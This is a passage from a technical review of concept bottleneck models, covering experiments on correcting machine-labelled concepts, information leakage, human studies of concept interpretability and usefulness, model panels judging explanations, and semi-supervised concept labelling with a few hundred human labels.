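Skirzyński and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using drawings of invented robots that belong to two types, Glorps and Drents. A program draws the robots, so the researchers know every body part, and they also set the rule that determines the type:

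score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if it does not. A robot with score s is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2s)), and the two types are equally common.

A robot with a round head, a round body, pointy feet and elbows, but none of the other features, scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 2 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees would lower the score to −1.5 and make it a Drent. The models receive the drawings at 32 by 32 pixels, where they detect knees no better than by guessing, so someone who can see the knees can supply information the models lack.

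Skirzyński and colleagues trained CBMs on five sets of concepts. The table gives the percentage of robots each model classified correctly, averaged over ten runs, as an error-free corrector fixed more concepts per robot. A black-box network classified 88% correctly.

| Concept set | Origin of the concepts and labels | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | Seven concepts from the rule, correct labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
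| People's incomplete list | 12 concepts people would list from a limited sample, correct labels | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Machine-labelled | The same 12 concepts, labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| LLM-written | 12 concepts from a language model, labels from CLIP | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| CLIP words | 12 single words that CLIP ranked highest, labels from CLIP | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

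The paper uses "discovered" for the incomplete list of concepts that annotators would write down after seeing some of the robots, not for concepts extracted from a model's activations. Every label for these concepts is correct. For the three automated sets, the paper uses a label-free CBM, whose concept predictor is trained to reproduce CLIP's scores.

The program corrects a robot only if the estimated chance that a correction would change the model's answer exceeds 20%. Suppose the model gives a round head a probability of 0.7, and its answer would change only if the head were not round. The chance of a change is then 30%, so the robot qualifies. "All" in the table means every concept of the robots that qualify.

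Correcting concepts raised accuracy by about eight points with correct labels but lowered it with each of the automated sets. Accuracy fell further as more of the automated concepts were corrected, and the fully corrected machine-labelled model was barely more accurate than a coin toss.

### A concept missing from the list

CBMs that used people's incomplete concept list were never as accurate as the black box, even with every concept corrected, because the list has no concept for "pointy feet". It has only the six foot shapes in the training drawings, and 40% of the test robots have one of four other shapes. For these robots, the model cannot add the 8 points that pointy feet are worth.

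After full correction, the model with the incomplete list got 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet right and 92% of the rest. The model with the true concepts got 91% and 93% right. A person cannot correct a concept that is not on the list, so better labels would not have closed this gap.

### Giving the model its own answers

The machine-labelled set uses the same 12 concepts as people's incomplete list, so the missing concept cannot explain why corrections help one model and harm the other. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections using the model's own answers, entering "present" for any concept the model had already marked as present. No concept's value changed, so a model that relied only on those values should have given the same predictions.

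The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that the program corrected.

| Concept set | Model's own answers entered | Correct values entered |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| People's incomplete list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| LLM-written | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| CLIP words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Accuracy can fall even when a person agrees with all of the model's concept answers. Suppose a lesion classifier computes z = −1 + 2 × streaks + dots from unbounded scores, where a positive score means "present". For one lesion, the streaks score is 0.2 and the dots score is 0.3, so z is −0.3 and the melanoma probability is 0.43. Both scores are positive, so the model already treats both concepts as present. Entering "present" in a label-free CBM replaces the concept's score with a high value, say 1.6. If a person confirms both answers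 this way, z rises to 3.8 and the probability to 0.98.

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage. The exact scores contained information about the robot's type beyond whether a concept was present, and any correction destroys that information. The machine-labelled row supports this well, because most of the loss occurred without any change in the concepts. The identical numbers for LLM-written concepts and CLIP words need more caution. They would arise if the "correct" values for those sets came from the same CLIP scores that the models had learned to copy, in which case the second column would not be a new test.

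### Skin lesions and birds

Toy drawings may exaggerate the problem. CLIP labelled the computer-generated images in Shapes3D and Elements badly, so it probably labels the robots worse than ordinary photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on two datasets of real photographs. Derm7pt contains photographs of skin lesions, which clinicians labelled for seven concepts. The other is a subset of the bird dataset, with about 1,400 photographs of 25 species and the crowd workers' original labels for all 312 attributes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

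| Dataset and source of training labels | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0 | 72.5 | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7 | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| Birds, crowd workers | 39.6 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
| Birds, CLIP | 84.8 | 83.6 | 44.5 |

On skin lesions, the two models are equally accurate until their concepts are corrected. The label-free model's accuracy is lowest, at 60.0%, when the program corrects up to two concepts, and recovers most of the loss once all seven are correct. A clinician with time to correct only one or two concepts would therefore lower the model's accuracy more than one who checked all seven.

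The bird result is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run. Up to ten corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and it collapsed when the program overwrote all 312 concepts. Some of the values the program entered were wrong because Skirzyński and colleagues did not clean the crowd labels by majority vote. The same noise lowered the accuracy of the model trained on those labels, which even after full correction was 14 points less accurate than the uncorrected label-free model. For someone who only wants to identify the species, the label-free model without corrections is the better choice.

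In a second version of the robots task, Drents are rare, so always answering "Glorp" is correct for 87.5% of robots. The machine-labelled CBM scored 87.5% before any corrections and 62.6% after up to one correction per robot. With true concepts, full correction raised accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%. The harm from correcting machine-labelled concepts therefore does not depend on one particular rule. Skirzyński and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to diagnose models, and expect findings to transfer to real tasks with the same underlying mechanism.

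### How a correction enters the model

The harm could also come from how the program enters a correction. For label-free CBMs, Skirzyński and colleagues set the concept's score to its 95th or 5th percentile, a rule they took from Koh and colleagues, who call it ad hoc. Koh and colleagues also trained a bird model that passes probabilities to the final classifier instead of unbounded scores, so a person can enter 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this model, but its error rate before corrections was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

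Shi and colleagues show how much the rule for correcting concept scores matters. They corrected the scores of a model trained on an object detector's labels, treating the detector's labels for the test images as correct. One method replaced all the model's scores with 0s and 1s. The others kept the scores but raised those of the concepts the detector had found, by an amount tied to δ, a typical high score.

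| Change to the scores | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Bird accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Add 0.5δ to concepts labelled present | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| Add δ | 84.7 | 77.2 |
| Add 2δ | 77.3 | 71.7 |
| Replace all scores with 0 or 1 | 49.4 | 58.6 |

So the same labels can raise ImageNet accuracy by five points or lower it by 32. The smallest addition corrected 41% of the wrong ImageNet predictions and made fewer than 3% of the right ones wrong. To test whether the names mattered, Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the concepts. Accuracy with the smallest addition was then 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds, so the gains depended on raising the right concepts.

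The gains are encouraging for machine-labelled concepts, but the labels may have revealed each image's class. The detector checks an image only for the concepts listed for its class, so a label of "present" also hints at the class. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this hint is strong. Deleting every concept not listed for the image's true class raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. The class alone determines that list, so the gain required no new information about what the image shows. Raising scores is also not enough, because a dermatologist who sees that the "streaks" are hairs needs to lower a score.

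How the final classifier is trained also affects how much corrections help. In the robots task, the ordinary CBM's final classifier learned from true concept values, which suits it to corrections, while a label-free CBM's learns from the model's own scores. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when the classifier was trained on the model's scores, even when people had labelled the concepts. Their arthritis model with a very low weight on concept labels did slightly worse when given the true values.

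Human labels do not guarantee that corrections will work. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that on SkinCon, whose labels come from a dermatologist, corrections increased the error unless the final classifier had been trained on the true labels. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a CBM trained on annotated concepts identified 98.8% of white blood cells in images but did not respond properly to corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage.

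### Models that hardly react

Because the ordinary CBM and the label-free CBM differ in their final classifiers, the fairest comparisons in the robots task come from other architectures, which Skirzyński and colleagues trained in the same way on every set of labels. One is the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number. For every image it computes one vector for "present", c⁺, and one for "absent", c⁻, and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

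c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

A correction sets p to 1 or 0. With correct labels for people's incomplete list of concepts, correcting every concept raised the CEM's accuracy from 85.8% to 87.6%. With CLIP's labels for the same concepts, accuracy stayed at 84.8%.

The CEM avoids the collapse because both vectors come from the image and can contain other information about it. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) explains that overwriting a score in an ordinary CBM destroys any information that had leaked into it, while switching a CEM from one vector to the other can leave the leaked information in place. The paper suggests that leakage may even be healthy in such models. The drawback, according to *V-CEM* (2025), is that part of the prediction depends on the image and not on the concepts. The program also found only about 5% of robots worth correcting, because changing a concept seldom changed the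 CEM's answer. For a dermatologist, a model whose answers don't change when she corrects its concepts is safer than one that collapses, but she still can't use it to fix a mistake.

Another architecture, the energy-based CBM, predicts from the image until someone makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. With CLIP's labels, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 66.2% after up to one correction per robot, and was 72.9% after full correction. With correct labels for the same concepts, full correction raised accuracy from 74.0% to 84.3%. Both cases use the same architecture and concepts, so the difference comes from the labels.

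In the CEM, information that bypassed the concepts did not make up for a gap in the concept list. A linear classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate at predicting whether the feet were pointy. One trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. So the vectors contained the information, but in a form that the final classifier had not learned to use.

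Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that, on images unlike the training data, leaked information keeps current models from improving as they should when an expert corrects their concepts. Their model, MixCEM, learns to use leaked information only when the image resembles the training data. They report better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections.

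### Who corrects, and how many concepts

A language model could supply the corrections more cheaply than a person. Skirzyński and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept. Gemini was also right about 80% of the time on the two datasets with correct labels. But its corrections achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert's.

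Gemini's mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needs correcting, where it was right half the time. To check the effect of these mistakes, the researchers swapped only the expert's and Gemini's answers about knees. Before the swap, with true concepts and up to one correction per robot, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, and Gemini lowered it to 83.9%. After the swap, accuracy was 88.5% with Gemini's corrections and 84.0% with the expert's. Swapping their answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

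A newer model might detect the knees. But a corrector's average accuracy would still be a poor guide to its usefulness, whether the corrector is a model or a person. The simulated expert makes mistakes evenly across concepts, while a real expert may get the same blurry details wrong as the model does.

Developers sometimes restrict the final classifier to match what experts believe, but this can reduce the benefit of correcting concepts. For example, they might require that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp. That requirement is wrong here, though it looks harmless because both types can have knees. It reduced the weight on knees to zero and made the CBM more accurate before corrections, since the model no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. Full correction then raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight.

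Corrections also take time. In another benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, CBMs check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and pass a board to a person when they are unsure. The models have to be right on 99% of the boards they decide. Without concept checks, an ordinary CBM saved 79.8% of the work. Letting a person check up to three concepts on each deferred board raised this to 81.9%. Checking all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, because about 42% of the deferred boards remained undecided after these checks.

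All the concept labels in the Sudoku task are correct, but its results suggest how much harm slightly worse labels could do. When the researchers made the digits harder to read, concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%. The share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the work saved without corrections fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

### Reported successes

Several papers report that corrections work on concepts found without human labels. Whether this helps a clinician depends on where the "correct" values came from.

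*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a method that learns which concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one also adjusts the others. Its final classifier receives only 0s and 1s, so it can't use the exact concept scores. On CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts from GPT-3, accuracy rose as a program replaced more of the predicted concept values with CLIP's labels. This shows that the final classifier responds sensibly to concepts as CLIP labels them, but a dermatologist may label them differently. If CLIP labels hairs in a skin image as streaks, this kind of test counts "streaks present" as the right answer.

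Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, fine-tune black-box networks to respond to concept corrections. The method normally needs a small set of images with concept labels, but they report that it still works when a VLM provides those labels. People then don't have to label the images, but it is still unclear whether the concepts match people's understanding of them or the VLM's.

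In other tests, the correction relies on the image's true class, which a doctor using the model for a diagnosis would not know. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan and colleagues (2026) describe images in text and classify the text. They took the 20 classes that their model most often got wrong and added one phrase to each image's description, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on three datasets. But the phrase was the top-ranked concept for the image's true class, whether or not it was visible in that image. *Chat-CBM* uses one language model as the final classifier and a second, which is given the true class, to choose which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. "Lazy intervention", in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), shifts the scores of a misclassified image by an amount computed in advance for its true class.

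*Chat-CBM* also calls direct corrections to existing models without concept labels "nearly infeasible" because a person would have to find the relevant concepts among hundreds or thousands.

A developer could instead remove bad concepts once, for all images. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10. Setting the contributions of 13 clearly irrelevant concepts to zero reduced the accuracy of a linear CBM from 96.4% to 85.1%, so the model had relied heavily on them. The paper's nonlinear model had five such concepts and lost only about one percentage point without them.

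In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), people named a model's concepts by inspection, and GPT-4o then proposed changes to the weights of the model's final classifier. The changes fixed some mistakes but were often so strong that they created new ones. The researchers then tuned their strength on the test images, so the result is a best case.

More convincing gains come from models trained with some human labels. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) trains text classifiers partly on concept labels from ChatGPT. It reports that accuracy rose substantially as a program corrected more concepts, even though the corrections used the percentile rule. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which uses human labels for some of its training images, reports that accuracy on bird images improved steadily with correction. Once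 all the concept groups were corrected, accuracy was comparable to that of a fully labelled CBM.

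## Studies with human participants

In most of the correction experiments, a program simulated the expert. Studies with human participants can test whether people think a concept is correct, recognise what it detects, and make better decisions when they see it. A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, "has feathers" is correct for every sparrow and easy to recognise, but it does not help people tell two species of sparrow apart.

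### Crowd ratings of machine-written concepts

In an early study, Yang and colleagues had 477 crowd workers check LaBo's concepts, which are phrases that GPT-3 writes and CLIP scores. For each of 11 datasets, they chose about 100 of the phrases with the largest weights for their class and collected three judgements of each.

A worker saw the phrase with 12 images and selected every image it described. For one measure, ten came from the class GPT-3 was describing. For the other, they were the ten with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase. The remaining two were random images from other classes, and Yang and colleagues discarded most answers that included either of them.

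Workers could also reject a phrase. At least two of the three workers did not know the words in 10.2% of the phrases, thought that 8.0% made no sense, and thought that 4.8% described nothing visible, so about 23% of the phrases were invalid. On average, a phrase described 24.0% of the images of its own class and 14.1% of the images that CLIP ranked highest for it.

The 24.0% may understate how often the phrases are correct, because a phrase can be true of a species without being visible in every photograph. The 14.1% is harder to explain this way, because CLIP could choose from the whole dataset and people still saw the phrase in fewer than two of its ten best images on average.

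This second figure rose to 22.5% when Yang and colleagues chose phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates. They suggest that LaBo's own selection favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. The selection can also favour phrases that CLIP matches to the wrong class. One of the three most heavily weighted phrases for horses in CIFAR-10 was "large bed in the back for carrying cargo". LaBo still classified 97.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

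Yang and colleagues describe the concepts as largely factual, which is too favorable given these numbers. On ImageNet, GPT-3's phrases scored better than phrases from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia. But those texts were not written as lists of visible features, so they are a weak substitute for an expert vocabulary such as SkinCon's.

The ratings also depend on who gave them, because a crowd worker may reject a medical term that a dermatologist uses every day. Both GPT-3 and this version of CLIP are old, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

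*RadPRISM* (2026) describes a chest x-ray model that learns its concepts from radiology reports. Readers marked the model's predictions as correct or incorrect one concept at a time. On about 100 x-rays from a public dataset, they accepted 98% of the predictions about pacemakers but only 77% of those about feeding tubes. These results are much more encouraging than LaBo's, but the 98% means less if few of the patients had a pacemaker. The method also still relies on expert knowledge, because its concepts come from reports that experts had already written.

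### Recognising discovered concepts

A discovered concept has no name, so researchers test whether people can work out what it detects. Wang and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on BotCL, which learns its concepts from the classification task. Participants saw images with the concept's region highlighted and chose phrases for it from a fixed list, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty participants judged each concept learned from handwritten digits, and 30 judged each concept learned from bird images.

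The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "none of them". The consistency rate is the share of pairs of participants who gave the same answer. For example, if 20 of 30 people chose "head" and the other ten chose "beak", the consistency rate would be 0.54. Wang and colleagues compared BotCL's regions with regions they marked themselves and with random scribbles.

| Highlighted regions | Digits: discovery, consistency | Birds: discovery, consistency |
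|---|---|---|
| Marked by the researchers | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.60 |
| BotCL | 0.83, 0.58 | 0.87, 0.53 |
| Random scribbles | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.20 |

BotCL comes close to the hand-marked regions on birds, and both are far above the scribbles. But choosing from a list is easier than thinking of a name, and a highlighted beak does not show whether the concept responds to the beak's shape, its colour or any beak. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers for different concepts overlapped. On birds, the overlap was 0.51 for the hand-marked regions, 0.55 for BotCL and 0.57 for the scribbles, so this measure hardly separated good concepts from meaningless ones.

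A stricter test is whether people can predict how a concept will respond to a new image. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested this with 377 participants and SAE features from six image networks. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and an artificial image generated to activate it. They then either clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to respond or described the feature in their own words.

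The score for a click depends on p, the share of the image where the feature responds less strongly than at the clicked spot. If p_μ is the value of p for a spot with an average response, then

score = 0.5 × p / p_μ for a click below the average, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) for a click above it

If p_μ is 0.7, a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.83. An average spot always scores 0.5, whether the feature responds to a small region or to most of the image. The table gives the median click score as a percentage, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and people's confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

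| Network | Click score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP, similar to CLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

People could usually predict where a feature would respond, which is good evidence that many SAE features are recognisable. However, CLIP's features were less recognisable than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size, and many annotation-free methods depend on CLIP.

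Participants were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, but DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and similarity. Only asking participants whether they understand a concept could therefore mislead researchers. In earlier studies, participants chose which of two new images activated a feature, and they could often eliminate one without understanding the feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, compared with 50% for guessing.

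Across six networks, there was no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's features were and how well it performed on standard tasks, but a sample this small could miss even a fairly strong relationship. Features that responded to small regions were much easier to recognise. This could make some useful medical concepts score poorly, such as the asymmetry of a whole lesion, which nobody can point to with one click.

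Participants had to say where a feature responds, but someone using a CBM needs to know whether the feature is present. Colin and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well each description fitted its feature. Other vision-language models gave similar results, so a quirk of CLIP is less likely to explain the scores, but none of the scores came from people.

### Whether concepts improve decisions

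*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of usefulness so far, but it does not compare annotation-free concepts with human-labelled ones. Each of its 705 participants either decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, or decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. They each judged ten items with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that used six concepts and was right about eight of the ten.

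The researchers chose the concepts from existing datasets and discovered none themselves. The sparrow model learned from the bird dataset's human labels. The concept labels for the emails came from language models, whose prompts drew on expert annotations of some of the emails. The email study had no version with human labels for comparison.

Participants either worked without the model, saw only its answer, saw its answer and concepts, or could also change the concepts and see whether the answer changed. The table shows how often participants were right in each condition.

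| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. People were not significantly more accurate with concepts than with the answer alone in either task. Concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. On those emails, 68% of people's answers were right when they could see the concepts, compared with 55% when they saw only the model's answer.

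About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. These people may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues think that motivation cannot fully explain their higher accuracy, because leaving out people who never changed concepts made no difference for emails.

Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they clearly noticed some of the mistakes but left two-thirds of the mistakes uncorrected. Simulating people with a program that corrects every error therefore overestimates how many errors they will correct, even when the images are easy.

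The email concepts were harder to judge. When two of the researchers labelled the test items, they initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. The researchers had also renamed some email concepts to make them easier to understand. For example, participants saw the name "update notification" for a concept the model had learned from labels for "curiosity". On the full set of test emails, the model found only 7% of the emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, although it classified 92% of all the emails correctly. These differences make it impossible to tell how much the machine labels contributed to the weaker benefit on emails.

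Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject right answers. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task, people who could see but not change the concepts seemed less likely to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts shown with it were wrong. The evidence for this effect was inconclusive on its own, but the effect differed significantly from the result for people who could change the concepts. If the effect is real, poor machine labels could make a model less useful even when its answers are accurate.

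*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), an earlier study, reports a similar pattern. Seeing concepts made people more accurate at a blackjack task (p = 0.042), but changing the concepts brought no significant gain. According to Bogani and colleagues, the study had only 13 people in each group. A second part, with dermatology experts, was too small to show a significant effect.

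Researchers could answer the question about human labels by repeating the sparrow task with two models that use the same six concepts, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from CLIP.

### Models as judges

Human studies are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to examine two SAE features. At that rate, one person would take more than 400 hours to check 2,000 features, and a reliable result requires several people per feature.

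Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, tested whether models could judge explanations in place of people. They first collected human judgments. Participants, mostly students, saw an image with its true class and two explanations, each consisting of a model's prediction and its top five concepts. The explanations came from three CBMs that need no human concept labels: label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite (the method from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*). Three participants compared each pair and chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. All three agreed on only 31% of the 900 pairs, so the human judgments are themselves an uncertain standard for evaluating the models' judgments.

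Five open-weight models, from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families, then scored every explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the five scores and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1:

quality = (sum of the five scores − 5) / 40

Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7, for example, give 0.70. The explanation with the higher total counts as the panel's choice.

| Human judgements used for comparison | Agreement with the panel | Expected by chance |
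|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Unanimous clear preferences | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The panel is clearly better than chance, but 70.7% is probably a little too high. Karadag and colleagues tried 21 combinations of judges and scales and chose the one that agreed best with these same human judgements on clear preferences. Adding up scores also makes ties rare, which raises agreement when every human judgement is a clear preference. When ties were included, one of the Qwen models alone did slightly better than the panel, at 57.5%. Agreement with unanimous preferences was only 66.7% on birds. The study included no medical images.

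Asking the models to compare two explanations directly worked less well. Swapping the order of the explanations changed 17% to 33% of the choices, depending on the model. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this problem.

A more serious problem arises when similar models create and judge the concepts. De Santis and colleagues used InternVL3.5 to name and label concepts in one version of M-CBM, and this panel includes a model from the same family. If both models mistake hairs for streaks, the judge may approve the error. Using several model families reduces the risk, but they could still share mistakes, especially on specialised images that are rare in all their training data. Agreement with students about birds and everyday scenes does not test for such mistakes, but comparing the panel with dermatologists on skin lesions would.

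The panel gave its highest scores on birds and ImageNet to the model from *Caption Bottleneck Models*. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark also helped create that model. The human study did not include it, so no person has checked its position in the ranking. In the caption model's own paper, a language model rated its bird concepts below those GPT-3 wrote for VLG-CBM. Both results could be right, because that comparison used lists of concepts for each class, while the panel judged explanations of individual images. But developers could choose different models depending on which automatic judge they relied on.

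### Convincing names

The panel ranked VLG-CBM second on birds, with a score of 0.59. But in De Santis and colleagues' test, it identified species just as well with phrases such as "bird pizza". Both results make sense if the model recognises the species by some other means and then displays phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that species.

Human judges have the same difficulty. Gong and colleagues asked volunteers whether there was "a clear causal relationship" between an explanation and the model's prediction. A volunteer can judge whether a red crown is a good reason to predict a certain species, but cannot tell from a picture and a list of phrases whether the model used the red crown. The volunteers also saw only images that the models had classified correctly, so they could not catch an explanation that made a wrong answer look right. *Clarity* (2026) describes a harder task, in which participants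 see only the concepts and their contributions and judge whether the model's prediction is correct.

Even success at that task would not prove that a concept has the right name. Suppose a "streaks" score responds to a ruler beside the lesion. A dermatologist who sees "streaks" next to a melanoma that has streaks will find the explanation correct, recognisable and useful. She would discover the mistake only if someone removed the ruler from the image and the score fell even though the streaks remained.

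## Adding a small number of human labels

A developer who cannot pay a dermatologist to label 3,000 photographs may be able to pay for 300. Networks such as CLIP give similar-looking photographs similar representations, even when they match the photographs to the wrong words. A few human labels could therefore define each concept, and the developer could use the similarity between images to extend those labels to the rest of the dataset.

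### Spreading labels to similar images

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a simple method that finds the labelled images most similar to each unlabelled image and averages their concept labels, giving closer images more weight. Suppose the three nearest labelled lesions are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so if only the first two have streaks, the new lesion gets a streaks label of 0.75.

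With one labelled photograph per bird species, the trained model's concept accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 96.4% for a concept embedding model (CEM) trained on every label. The 89.0% is only about 9 percentage points better than always answering "absent", which would be right about 80% of the time because only about a fifth of the bird concepts are present in a typical photograph.

An average also gives no warning when even the nearest labelled image looks quite different. VH-CBM, which Debole and colleagues introduced in May 2026, deals with this by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It works as follows:

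1. An image encoder, either CLIP's or DINOv3's, turns every training image into a vector.
2. People label all the concepts in 40 randomly chosen images.
3. A Gaussian process for each concept uses these labels to estimate the concept in every other image.
4. A program draws 95 more images at random and asks people about the concepts with the most uncertain estimates. For the 39 concepts in CelebA, this means 2,340 of the 3,705 possible questions, as many as it takes to label 60 images in full.
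5. Steps 3 and 4 run five times, which brings the total to the equivalent of 340 labelled images.
6. A linear classifier learns the task from the estimated concepts of all the training images. This step needs the correct answer for each image but no further concept labels.

The Gaussian process measures how similar two images with vectors a and b are by

K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

where training sets α and ρ. A simplified case with α = ρ = 1 and a single labelled lesion shows the effect. The lesion has streaks, which counts as +1, and 0 means no evidence either way. For a new lesion at distance 0.5, K is 0.88. The estimate is also 0.88, and its variance is 1 − 0.88², or about 0.22. For a lesion at distance 3, K is 0.01, so the estimate is close to 0 and the variance is almost 1. The program would ask a dermatologist about the second lesion first.

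### What 340 labelled images achieve

The table gives concept F1, averaged over "present" and "absent" and then over all concepts. Always answering "absent" would score roughly 0.45. The two VH-CBM figures are for CLIP and DINOv3.

| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Label-free CBM, no human labels | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
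| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions (Derma) | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.86 |

A few hundred labelled images close most of the gap between label-free CBM and full human labelling on every dataset except CelebA, where they close about half of it. On birds and skin lesions, VH-CBM beats the fully labelled model, but part of its advantage comes from the encoder, because the fully labelled model uses ResNet18, a small and old image network. When both use CLIP's vectors, VH-CBM comes within about three points of a linear probe trained on all the bird labels.

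The bird result may also be partly due to the usual majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. About 160 of the 200 species would appear in 340 randomly chosen photographs, and an encoder that groups birds by species could then copy the right labels to other photographs of those species.

A linear probe is a simpler way to use 340 labeled images. VH-CBM had better concept F1 in six of eight comparisons (four datasets with two encoders each). In the other two, CelebA and skin lesions with DINOv3, the probe did as well or slightly better. VH-CBM also had the advantage of a method for selecting which images to label, while the probe used randomly chosen ones. With randomly chosen images, VH-CBM won only four of the eight comparisons at 340 images, though it did better with fewer.

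Asking about the most uncertain concepts, rather than randomly selected ones, raised the final concept F1 by one to three points with CLIP. With DINOv3, it lowered F1 by two to four points on three datasets and made no difference on birds.

The clearest advantage over a probe is better calibration. The table shows calibration error (0 is ideal) for models that use CLIP's vectors and 340 labelled images.

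| Method | Shapes3D | CelebA | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The fully labelled CBM's errors are 0.32 or higher, possibly because its training gives extra weight to rare concepts, which tends to raise their scores. A clinician could treat VH-CBM's percentages as roughly accurate, at least for lesions like those in the dataset.

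VH-CBM's concepts are still not cleanly separated, despite their better scores. On CelebA, its disentanglement rating is 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3, compared with 0.75 for the fully labelled CBM. Debole and colleagues leave leakage to later work and do not test what happens when people correct the concepts.

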